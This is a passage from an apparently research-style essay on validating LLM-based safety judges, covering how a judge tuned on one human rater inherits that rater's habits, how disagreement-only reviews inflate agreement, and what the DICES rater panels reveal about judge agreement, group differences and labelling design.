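| Judge tuned on A | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Judge tuned on B | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Each copy's agreement rises more with the rater it was tuned on, as we would expect if it had learned that person's threshold or reading of the rubric. If the only difference between the raters were that A was more careful than B, both copies' agreement would rise more with A.

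A gain in agreement with every rater can also be misleading, because the judge may have learned only one rater's habits. If A and B have a kappa of 0.70 with each other, a judge that copied A perfectly would also reach 0.70 with B, up from 0.54. Its kappa with A would be 1.00, far above A's kappa with any other person, so comparing it with the human-human baseline would reveal the copying.

### How a rater's habits reach the judge

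The tuning rater may influence the judge before labelling anything, by writing the judge's rubric. Suppose a company's policy forbids help with illegal acts, and the rater who turns it into a rubric adds that a response counts as safe if it warns the user first. The judge will apply that rule to every response with a warning. Checking the judge against new raters may not reveal the problem, because they usually receive the same rubric and will apply the added rule too. Researchers could catch this by giving some of the new raters the original policy instead.

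Repeatedly editing a judge's prompt is probably the easiest way to teach it one rater's habits by accident. A developer runs the judge, lists its disagreements with the rater, adds an instruction to fix them, and runs it again. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 disagreements, of which 12 come from the judge misreading the rubric, five from the rater's own interpretation of it, and three from the rater's slips. The developer has no other labels, so he or she treats all 20 as the judge's mistakes. On new items, fixing the 12 misreadings improves agreement with every rater, fixing the five differences in interpretation improves it only with the rater used for tuning, and fixing the three slips doesn't improve it with anyone.

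*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that prompts edited in this way become tailored to the labelled examples. It recommends separate stages for exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it. This protects well against overfitting to items, but it doesn't protect against overfitting to the rater if one person supplies the labels for every stage.

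*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful example of what held-out items can reveal. The study isn't about safety; its judges scored, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a generated sentence reported the data it was based on. The researchers edited the judge's prompt while running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, using 540 labelled sentences. They then gave the finished prompt to five judges and tested them on another 108 sentences, which they had labelled after finalizing the prompt.

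| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning items | Weighted kappa, 108 new items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kochelka and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused DeepSeek's fall. The new items do not seem to have been harder overall, because the other four judges did about as well on them as before. DeepSeek's exact matches fell less, from 54.8% to 48.1%, which could be chance with only 108 items (own calculation). Overfitting is still the most natural explanation, since the researchers had adjusted the prompt specifically to DeepSeek's mistakes.

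Kimi scored sentences based on false data 0.049 points lower than sentences based on true data, while DeepSeek scored them 0.177 points lower. If the researchers had used DeepSeek as the only judge, they might have reported a clear effect where there was hardly any.

The authors labelled both sets, so the 108 sentences are new items labelled by the same raters. Four people agreed on guidelines, discussed unclear cases and revised their scores together, leaving one final label per sentence. This makes one person's habits less likely to dominate than in a single-rater check. But if the four had settled on an unusual reading and written it into the prompt, Kimi's kappa could still have held steady at 0.71.

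Instead of describing the standard, a developer can put labelled examples in the judge's prompt (few-shot prompting). In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), an automatic optimiser built such examples from 20 labelled samples. On ten other samples, the judge's average alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten samples are too few to estimate the size of the gain well, and the result shows whether the gain carries over to other raters only if the ten samples were labelled by different people from the first 20.

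When a prompt contains only a few examples, each label has a lot of weight. If one of four examples reflects the rater's odd reading, that reading makes up a quarter of the evidence the judge receives. Using majority labels reduces this risk. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used them in its few-shot condition, with four randomly chosen examples.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, took its example labels and test labels from different people. Its judges saw labels from crowdworkers, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with their own labels on 60 responses to 30 prompts. Seeing the crowdworkers' labels brought the judges' verdicts closer to the researchers' labels. Copying the researchers' habits cannot explain this, because the judges had not seen the researchers' labels. The gain is weaker evidence about new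 items, because the crowdworkers' labels always concerned the same prompt and, in one condition, included labels for the response being judged.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights, usually uses many more labels and so can pick up subtler habits. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) states that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inevitably inherit the evaluators' biases and inconsistencies. This seems right for consistent biases but too strong for random slips, which don't carry over to new items.

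For the safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025), three raters labelled each response used for fine-tuning, and the majority label became the training label. One rater's unusual reading therefore enters the training data only if a second rater shares it. The benchmark's judges also have a threshold that can be adjusted to make them more or less cautious. A threshold like this can correct a judge that has learned one rater's strictness, but not one that has learned to ignore any instructions a response gives after a warning.

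### When the rater moves towards the judge

High agreement between a judge and one rater can also arise because the rater changes their labels. Researchers often ask a rater to look again at the items on which the judge disagreed, and some of those disagreements are the rater's mistakes. But a review limited to disagreements can only leave agreement the same or raise it.

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, describe how this happened in their own study, which measured tool use rather than safety. They used a simple text-matching classifier to count how often a model wrote out a request to use a software tool that the surrounding software failed to recognise. One rater labelled 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's labels. The rater and the classifier agreed on 86.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.713.

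The rater then re-examined the 13 outputs that the rater and the classifier had labelled differently, and changed ten labels to match the classifier's. Kappa rose to 0.936. Wang and Sang later checked the procedure and concluded that kappa had risen because the rater re-examined only the disagreements, so the rise was not evidence of reliability. They reported a second rater's labels instead.

They have good reason to be suspicious of the 0.936. If the rater had decided each of the 13 outputs by coin toss, kappa would still have risen to about 0.86 (own calculation). A reader who saw only the final kappa could not tell how much of it came from careful rereading.

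Even so, many of the reversals were probably correct. The classifier found a tool request in 12 outputs where the rater saw none. In 11 of them, the rater apparently stopped at a block of code and missed the request further down. In the other, the labelling form cut the text off before the request began. The second rater saw every output in full and did not know the classifier's labels or the first rater's. This rater also had a kappa of 0.936 with the classifier.

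Wang and Sang then gave a third person all 15 outputs on which the two raters and the classifier had not all agreed. This person, who did not see anyone's labels, disagreed with the classifier on six. The classifier's kappa against the resulting labels was 0.871, so the first review had overstated agreement, but not by much.

Wang and Sang blame the choice of outputs, and do not say that the first rater knew the classifier's verdicts. But with only two labels, a rater who learns that the classifier's verdict differed from their own can infer what it was. The rater in this study also saw the matched passage, the classifier's evidence for its verdict, again on its own. Either could lead a hesitant rater to adopt the classifier's verdict.

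If a safety team has a rater review only the labels that the judge disputes, the rater and the judge may end up agreeing more closely with each other than with anyone else. Tuning the judge on the revised labels then trains it partly on its own earlier verdicts. Mixing in items on which the rater and the judge agreed makes the disputed items harder to recognise and may also uncover mistakes they both made.

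### How much a model can learn about one person

This problem predates the use of language models as judges. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta argued that machine learning can tolerate disagreement between labellers if it looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the model learns the pattern along with the task, and its measured performance is higher than its real performance.

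When a judge learns one rater's habits, measuring its agreement with only that rater can make it look better than a more accurate judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two raters each depart from the shared standard on 10% of responses, the first at random and the second whenever a response opens with a warning. A judge that learns everything it can from the first rater will match that rater on 90% of new responses and a third rater who always follows the standard on 100%. A judge that learns everything it can from the second rater will match that rater on 100% and the third rater on 90%.

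Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested how much models rely on information about who produced their data. They used three datasets in which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences and also set the correct labels. In one experiment, they added the writer's identity to each example. In another, they tested the model on writers whose work was not in the training data, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

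| Dataset | Accuracy without the writer's identity | Accuracy with it | Largest fall on groups of unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6% | 55.3% | 10 points |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 82.9% | 84.5% | 5 points |

The gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of unseen writers, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets, it fell for only about half the groups.

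To test whether unseen writers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of a writer's examples into the training data without changing its total size. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question-answering datasets, though it should have changed little if the questions were just hard. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because that dataset is far larger and less dominated by a few writers.

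These numbers probably overstate the danger for safety judges. A crowdworker who writes a question leaves traces in its wording that the model can use to guess who wrote it. A safety rater usually labels text that a model wrote, so only the labels can reflect the rater's habits. Geva and colleagues advise that the test set should come from different annotators than the training set, and this applies in both cases.

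Other researchers have tried to model individual raters on purpose, so that minority views are not lost when labels are decided by majority. Davani and colleagues (2022) gave a model one shared representation of the text and a separate layer for each rater. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, added learned vectors for each rater to six language models and tested them on eight datasets. On four that had more than 50 raters each, predictions of individual raters' labels improved by 4–17%. The same people labeled the training and test data, so these gains are for new items labeled by raters the models had already seen in training.

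One method in Deng and colleagues represents a rater by averaging vectors for the labels that person gave to other items. When there are only two labels, this average depends only on the rater's flag rate (own observation). On the study's largest hate-speech dataset, which has two labels, this method predicted individual labels better than a unique vector for each rater did, in all six models. It improved on ignoring the rater by only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Still, raters on that dataset had labelled only about 60 items each, so the result suggests that a person's general strictness is easy to learn from limited data.

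*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares modeling each rater individually with a compromise that clusters raters who tend to agree and models each cluster's view. Clusters could help the developer of a safety judge see whether the rater whose labels were used to tune it belongs to a large group or agrees with few others.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tuned a safety judge on one rater and compared its gains on that rater's labels with its gains on other raters' labels, although a thorough search might find one. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study, and it concerns the meaning of sentences. In one of its two datasets, four raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. The researchers then tried to make small language models imitate each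 rater on new items.

| Method | Qwen3 matches the target rater | Llama 3.2 matches the target rater |
|---|---|---|
| No examples from the rater | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| Written profile of the rater | 49.2% | 33.8% |
| 50 examples in the prompt | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| 50 examples and a profile | 54.5% | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the rater's labels | 63.8% | 51.2% |

Fine-tuning on hundreds of labels from each rater clearly worked better than prompting for these small models. Much larger models narrowed the gap using only prompting, so a current frontier judge may learn more of a rater's habits from few-shot examples than the table shows.

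The figures compare each model only with its target rater, so they do not show that the models learned anything specific to that rater. Llama started at about random guessing, so much of its gain may have come from learning the task. Kappas between pairs of the four raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, or roughly 54–61% raw agreement if they used the three labels equally often (own calculation). Qwen's 63.8% is only slightly higher, and a model that had learned only what the four raters have in common might match it.

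Chen, Hong and colleagues provide better evidence by testing whether the outputs were recognisable as the target rater's. On their scale, 0 means no more recognisable than outputs imitating the other raters, and 1 means as recognisable as the rater's own work. Fine-tuned Qwen scored 0.86. The test used labels and explanations together, so some of the score reflects writing habits such as sentence length, which are irrelevant for a judge that returns only a label.

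Individual raters' habits were also much easier to detect across many labels. A classifier identified which of the four raters had produced a single human label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 96% when it was given the average of 50. A developer who spot-checks a few of a judge's verdicts could therefore easily miss a habit that affects the overall results.

Chen, Hong and colleagues already have a tuned model for each rater and every rater's labels on the same items. Measuring each model's label accuracy against each of the four raters, before and after tuning, would provide the missing test for their task. A safety version would need a tuned model for each rater and every rater's labels on the same AI responses, probably several hundred of them, so that the raters disagree on enough items.

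### When matching one person is the aim

Some developers have a good reason to tune a judge on one person. Suppose a company's head of safety policy decides which responses its chatbot may give. If three contractors label a response differently from her, they have misapplied the policy. A judge tuned on the contractors' majority label would apply a policy that the company never adopted. On this view, a judge that agrees with her but not with other raters is not flawed, because the other raters have no authority over the standard.

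The argument fits prescriptive labelling better than descriptive labelling. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) builds the same distinction into a statistical model. The model allows each crowdworker to perceive harm differently, but assumes that trained raters share the understanding of severity set out in their strict guidelines. If that assumption holds for a policy, one trained rater is nearly as good as several.

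The defence covers the expert's decisions about the policy, but not every label she gives. She may be stricter on Monday morning, or dislike a certain tone without having decided that it makes a response unsafe. If she reviewed an obvious mislabelling, like the joke that Gupta and Tanwisuth's rater put under source isolation, she would probably withdraw the label. Until then, a judge could learn the mistake if she made it often enough.

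A second trained reader can help separate what is in the policy from what is only in the expert's head:

1. Draw new responses, including plenty near the borderline.
2. Have the second reader label them from the written policy, without seeing the expert's labels or the judge's.
3. Compare the judge with the expert, and the second reader with the expert, on the same responses.
4. Ask the expert to rule on the disputed responses, mixed with some undisputed ones, without showing who gave which label.

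If the second reader matches the expert about as well as the judge does, the written policy probably accounts for most of what the judge has learned. Suppose instead that the judge matches her on 95% of responses and the second reader matches her on only 80%. The judge has then probably learned something that the policy does not state. The second reader may also just be careless, so it helps to have both people label some responses twice. If the expert stands by a disputed label, she can add the reason to the policy; otherwise, developers should correct the label before they tune the judge again.

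In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses with the same codebook the judge used, and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the other labels. Where the two experts agreed, the judge matched them on 84–96% of responses for most questions in the codebook. On a question with four possible answers about what happened to the disputed claim, it matched them on only 44.9%. One expert's habits can't explain that failure, because both experts had labelled those responses the same way. Reducing the question to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim raised the figure to 85.2%.

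On safety labels, a second reader may agree with the first less than the defence requires. In *MUSE* (2026), a system for testing the safety of models that handle text, images and other media, two people labelled 50 responses. When the five labels were grouped into two, the two people had a kappa of 0.69 with each other, and the judge had a kappa of 0.57 with human labels. The grouping avoided the boundary for full compliance, which the paper calls "intrinsically subjective". With 50 responses, the true kappa between the two people could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9 (own calculation, assuming chance agreement near 50%), a range too wide to show whether one reader would have been enough.

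A second reader may also disagree for a reason unrelated to the policy, such as having seen a different version of the text. Wang and Sang's two raters had a kappa of 0.736 over all the outputs but 0.967 on the 62 that both saw in identical form. Most of their disagreements concerned long outputs that the first rater had received in shortened form. Checking that both readers saw the same text is therefore a sensible step before rewriting a policy.

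Relying on a single expert's labels is easier to defend for a company's content filter than for a published benchmark. The company is entitled to its own policy, and the filter is supposed to enforce it. Readers of an attack success rate usually want to know how often a model does something harmful, and no single rater has the authority to settle that. Researchers can still rely on one expert if they say whose policy the labels follow and publish that policy in enough detail for a second person to try to reproduce the labels.

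## What large rater panels show about safety judges

Researchers can learn whether one or two raters' labels are typical only by having a large panel label the same AI outputs, and such panels are expensive. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published labels from two such panels in *DICES Dataset*, and later studies of safety judges have relied on this data.

### The DICES conversations and raters

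In the conversations, which last at most five turns, people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Raters read the whole conversation but judged only the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the United States and India | 123, all in the United States |
| Raters per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Labelling plan | Each rater labelled part of the set | Every rater labelled every conversation |
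| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Raters first said whether they could understand the conversation. They then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of a policy on polarising topics and endorsements. Any "yes" made the rater's overall label unsafe. If there was no "yes", any "unsure" made it unsure. After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters from DICES-350 for poor work, just over 60% of the overall labels were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

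Under this rule, one mistake can decide the overall label. Suppose a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions (an invented rate) and the mistakes are independent. The rater would call 28% of safe replies unsafe with 16 questions and 38% with 24 (own calculation). Raters with identical views could therefore disagree often, and flag rates from the two sets are hard to compare.

For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. The 104 raters who remained were 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latinx, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Age was less balanced, with 49 raters from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

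Each DICES-350 conversation also has an expert label, which one trust-and-safety specialist chose and a pool of five others verified. It differed from the panel's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% only the expert label was unsafe, and on 4% only the majority label was. If the experts called half of the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, their kappa with the majority was about 0.32 (own calculation). A judge tuned on these experts would look far too strict to the panel, even if it applied the experts' policy perfectly.

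### Separating sincere disagreement from noise

Aroyo and colleagues treat differences between raters as diversity and do not assume that researchers should remove them. They still had to remove careless work, so they looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label or who worked suspiciously fast (the median was 120 seconds per conversation). Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, add that the team also looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, and inspected all suspicious cases by hand before excluding anyone.

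A rater's speed is better evidence of carelessness than disagreement with other raters, because speed does not depend on which label the rater chose. Excluding raters who often disagree raises agreement among the rest, whether the excluded raters were careless or held a sincere minority view. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to tell sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

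Repeat labels from the same rater would help, but DICES has few of them because only 13 raters took part in both rounds of labelling the 990 conversations.

### GPT-4 and the panel average

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested how well five language models, all now old, matched the DICES-350 panel. They removed 11 raters who had disagreed with the majority on more than 80% of conversations, which left 112. For each conversation, they computed the share of raters who called the reply unsafe, then correlated these shares with each model's ratings.

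GPT-4 did best when it wrote a short analysis before rating. Its ratings on a 1-to-5 scale had a correlation of 0.61 with the panel average, which fell to 0.59 when Movva and colleagues reduced the scale to two labels. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.60 and 0.58 without the analysis. The median rater's correlation was 0.51, and GPT-4 with two labels ranked at the 81st percentile of individual raters.

The average of three random raters, though, matched the panel average better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.72. When Movva and colleagues split the panel into random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95, so noise in the panel average cannot explain most of GPT-4's errors.

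A standard formula connects these figures. If ρ is the typical correlation between two raters, the average of n raters should correlate with the average of a very large panel at

√[nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

For one rater this is √ρ, so a value of 0.51 implies that ρ is about 0.26. The formula then predicts 0.72 for three raters. The related formula for two halves of 56 raters predicts 0.95. Both predictions match the published values, so it seems reasonable to use the formula for other panel sizes (own calculation):

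| Raters averaged | Expected correlation with a very large panel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.94 |

By this measure, GPT-4's two-label ratings were equivalent to about one and a half raters. The first row matters more for anyone who checks a judge against one person, because that check would strongly favor a judge that copied the person over one that reproduced the panel average. Against the median rater, a perfect copy would correlate at 1.00 and a judge that perfectly reproduced the panel average at only 0.51. The copy would also correlate at only 0.51 with the panel.

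GPT-4 was about as strict as the panel's majority but applied the standard differently. It passed 27 replies that most raters called unsafe and flagged 21 that most called safe. In 17 of the 27, the user asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot said something innocuous. In 15 of the 21, the chatbot expressed a stereotype or failed to object to a user's hateful remark.

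Judges also disagree about advice on regulated matters such as finance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses about these matters unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other five judges were much more permissive. A developer could settle this disagreement by adding one sentence to the rubric.

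### Newer judges on the same conversations

In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) used DICES-350 to test whether newer models could replace a human rater. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels per conversation, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement score for any number of raters, falls by more than an allowed margin. They kept all 123 raters and all three label categories, and the raters' alpha was 0.20.

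Ten of the 11 judges lowered alpha under the default prompt, which asked for brief reasoning before the label. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, which the table shows alongside the five proprietary judges.

| Judge | Alpha, default prompt | Alpha, best prompt | Passes with best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.22 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.16 | 0.19 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.16 | 0.19 | Yes |
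| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.10 | 0.12 | No |
| Gemini-3.7 Flash | 0.06 | 0.10 | No |

General ability does not explain this order, because Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, did better here than much stronger ones. Across the study's 20 datasets, which also cover images, audio and video, Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16, and Gemma-3-12B passed on eight of the 17 it attempted.

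A pass on DICES-350 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08. A judge could therefore lower alpha from 0.20 to 0.13 and still pass, if there were enough conversations to measure the drop precisely (own calculation). Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and DICES-350 is exactly at that minimum.

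### How a judge can follow the average and still lower agreement

The two studies seem to conflict. GPT-4 correlated with the panel better than most individual raters did, while most of the newer judges lowered the panel's agreement. The studies used different models, prompts and rater exclusions, any of which could explain the difference. The choice of measure may also contribute, because correlation doesn't account for the judge's threshold, just as it didn't account for strictness in Sunkavalli's essay audit, while alpha does.

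An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose raters flag 30% of replies and have an alpha of 0.20. Three judges each correlate at 0.59 with the panel average, but their flag rates differ. Each judge replaces one of three raters:

| Judge's flag rate (invented) | Disagreement with a typical rater | Alpha with the judge on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 47% | 0.14 |
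| 10% | 27% | 0.19 |

The judge that flags as often as the raters raises alpha, and the strict judge lowers it to 0.14 (own calculation, from the formulas in Omar and colleagues' appendix). The lenient judge disagrees with raters least often but still lowers alpha slightly, because it rarely flags anything and the correction for chance therefore removes more of its agreement.

The effect of prompts fits this explanation. All five proprietary judges did best on DICES-350 when the prompt included five labelled examples, which could show a judge the raters' threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. But labelled examples can also teach a judge how raters treat advice or stereotypes, which is separate from a general threshold. Movva and colleagues found that examples reduced correlation by about 0.1 in the older models, perhaps because the models relied too heavily on details of the example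 conversations. Researchers could test the threshold explanation by reporting each judge's flag rate and correlation alongside its alpha.

### Disagreement between groups and within them

Raters disagreed both between and within racial groups about a chatbot reply on lynching. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called the reply unsafe. At these rates, a Black rater and a white rater would disagree about 56% of the time, two white raters 46% of the time, and two Black raters 42% of the time (own calculation, counting "unsure" as not unsafe). The gap between the groups accounts for 12 of the 56 points, even though Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate group differences.

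Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to the whole dataset of 101,286 labels from 252 raters, with a separate adjustment for each rater and each conversation. These adjustments alone accounted for 58.8% of the variation on the model's underlying scale. Adding effects for race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%, and allowing race to interact with the other factors left it at 60.4%.

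Demographics can still matter despite that small rise, because a rater's own adjustment already includes any effect of belonging to a group. On their own, the demographic and round effects accounted for 28–30% of the variation. The demographic share is probably much smaller than that, since the round of data collection produced the largest differences, and the last round used different conversations. The remaining 40% or so combines raters' reactions to particular conversations with random error, which the model cannot separate without repeat labels.

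Race and gender had no clear effect separately but did in combination. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to choose a label other than "safe", and East Asian women were less likely than white raters to choose "unsafe". Age also had an effect, but the paper's text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for it. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters.

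Movva and colleagues measured the correlation between each rater's safety ratings and GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across the panel. Within groups defined by race and gender, it ranged from 0.075 among Latinx women to 0.132 among Asian men. Race and gender were therefore weak predictors of how closely GPT-4 would match an individual rater.

They also found that GPT-4 did not match any group's average rating significantly better or worse than it matched the average of a random set of raters of the same size. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 treated the groups equally. For Latinx women, any correlation from 0.44 to 0.64 would have been consistent with chance, so a meaningful gap could have gone undetected.

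GPT-4 also could not predict which group would object more to a reply. Movva and colleagues asked it to compare white raters separately with Black, Asian and Latinx raters, and its predictions had almost no correlation with the real differences. When they asked for a rating on behalf of a particular group, GPT-4 usually gave the same rating as before. The evidence from this model suggests that telling a judge to answer as a member of a group is a poor substitute for recruiting people from that group.

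### Testing a judge within each group

Omar and colleagues repeated their test within 13 overlapping groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. For each group, the judge replaced one of three raters, all from that group. Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only in the Latinx group, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed there and in two others.

Omar and colleagues conclude that the test exposed a misalignment that the pooled result had averaged out. Their simulations show how this can happen when one group supplies most of the raters. A judge that follows that group usually passes, while one that faithfully follows the smaller group rarely does.

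The evidence for a specific problem with Latinx raters is weaker. All of the failures were narrow, and failing this test means only that the data did not rule out a loss of agreement larger than the margin. Latinx raters also agreed with each other more than any other group did, with an alpha of 0.25 against 0.14 for white raters. Replacing one of them with a judge can therefore reduce agreement by more, and the test allowed a smaller loss for this group. The judges may have failed because these raters were unusually consistent with each other, rather than because the judges captured their views less well.

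A judge good enough to pass in any one group 95% of the time would pass in all 13 only about half the time if the results were independent (own calculation). The groups share raters, so the real chance would be higher, but a developer should still expect some good judges to fail in at least one group. Repeating the test with new Latinx raters would be more informative than adding more groups.

### Crossed and sparse labelling

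DICES-350 has a crossed design, in which every rater labels every item, so any two raters can be compared on the same conversations. Researchers can see which raters are strict, compute every pairwise kappa, and leave out one rater at a time. But at the median speed, one rater needs nearly 12 hours to label all 350 conversations, and 104 raters need about 1,200 hours in total (own arithmetic). Raters probably also make more mistakes as they tire.

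In a sparse design, such as DICES-990, each rater labels only some of the items. Omar and colleagues built their test for such data, and in simulations its results hardly changed when each rater labelled one item instead of 200, because the test never uses the raters' identities. It can support the claim that a judge is as good as a typical member of the pool, but it cannot detect whether the judge copies one particular member.

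Researchers can compare two raters' strictness only on items that both have rated, so a practical compromise is to give all raters the same core set and divide the remaining items among them. The core set provides the data for the pairwise table, and the remaining items cover more kinds of response.

Researchers can estimate how consistently a panel labels with fairly few repeat labels. If ten raters each relabel 20 items and match their own earlier label about 75% of the time, the standard error of the self-agreement rate is about 3 percentage points for the panel and about 10 for any single rater (own calculation). Twenty repeats per rater are therefore enough to estimate the panel's consistency but too few to rank its members by it.

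### More raters or more items

Aroyo and colleagues leave the ideal number of raters per conversation to future work. The answer depends on what the researchers want to estimate. Suppose they want to know how often a judge agrees with a typical rater, using a crossed design with R raters and I items. Then

variance of the estimate = V(rater) / R + V(item) / I + V(rest) / (R × I)

V(rater) measures how much the judge's agreement varies from one rater to another, V(item) how much it varies from one item to another, and V(rest) everything else. Say that the judge agrees with the average rater on 70% of items, that this rate varies between raters with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that V(item) is 0.06 (all invented). With about 1,000 labels to spend, the designs compare as follows (own calculation):

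| Design | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 rater, 1,000 items | 8.1 |
| 5 raters, 200 items | 4.2 |
| 10 raters, 100 items | 3.7 |
| 50 raters, 20 items | 5.7 |
| About 1,000 raters with one label each, 3 per item | 1.8 |

The single-rater design is the worst. Its standard error is 8.1 points, though a formula that accounts only for item sampling would give 1.4.

The best crossed design has R / I equal to V(rater) / V(item), which is about one rater for every nine items here. The sparse design in the last row is much more precise because it averages over so many people, but it requires recruiting and training all of them, and it doesn't measure any one person's habits.

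Once a pool contains many different people, labeling more items often helps more than adding labels to each item. In Omar and colleagues' simulations with 600 labels in total, their test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the raters when there were 100 items with six labels each, and 96% when there were 200 items with three labels each. The simulated raters in these runs all made the same kind of error, so the comparison leaves out the main reason for adding raters.

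Safety checks may need more items than these figures suggest, because the simulations used four labels. With two labels and 200 items, the test accepted only 82% of the better judges. Researchers who want the views of particular groups also need enough raters in each group, which a pool of ten people cannot provide.

### Items with more than one defensible label

Adding more raters will not resolve a disagreement if both labels are reasonable. In one DICES conversation, a user asked what to do about a cough and the chatbot recommended tea. Movva and colleagues report that 63% of raters labeled this unsafe, while GPT-4 rated it completely safe. A rubric could reasonably count the reply as safe because it is harmless, or as unsafe because it is health advice from a chatbot.

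Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and study how forcing raters to choose a single label can change which judge looks best. In an invented example, 60 of 100 replies have one correct label, and the other 40 could reasonably be called either safe or unsafe. When forced to choose, most raters call all 40 safe. Judge X is right on 57 of the 60 clear replies and calls the other 40 unsafe. Judge Y is right on 50 of the clear replies and calls the other 40 safe. Judge Y therefore looks better when scored against the majority label, by 90 to 57, but Judge X leads 97 to 90 if either label counts as correct on the 40 unclear replies.

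| Judge (invented) | Matches the majority label | Gives a defensible label |
|---|---|---|
| X | 57% | 97% |
| Y | 90% | 90% |

Judge Y looks far better than judge X against the majority label, but it makes ten mistakes on the clear replies, while X makes three. Y scores higher on the forced labels mostly because its verdicts match the raters' preference on questions that the rubric leaves open. If one tuning rater supplied the labels, that preference might be that person's alone.

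The "unsure" option in DICES does not reliably identify raters who find both labels defensible. A rater may be sure that both are defensible, or may choose "unsure" because the conversation makes no sense. Studies also treat the answer differently, with Movva and colleagues counting it as safe and Homan and colleagues placing it between safe and unsafe. Researchers could instead ask raters to mark every label they would accept.

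Accepting any defensible label also hides differences between judges. X and Y would both score well, but X would call 40 more of the disputed replies unsafe, so a study of attack success would get very different rates depending on which judge it used. If the rate matters, someone has to decide how the rubric treats those 40 replies. The raters' votes show where the rubric needs a decision, but counting more votes would not settle what it should be.
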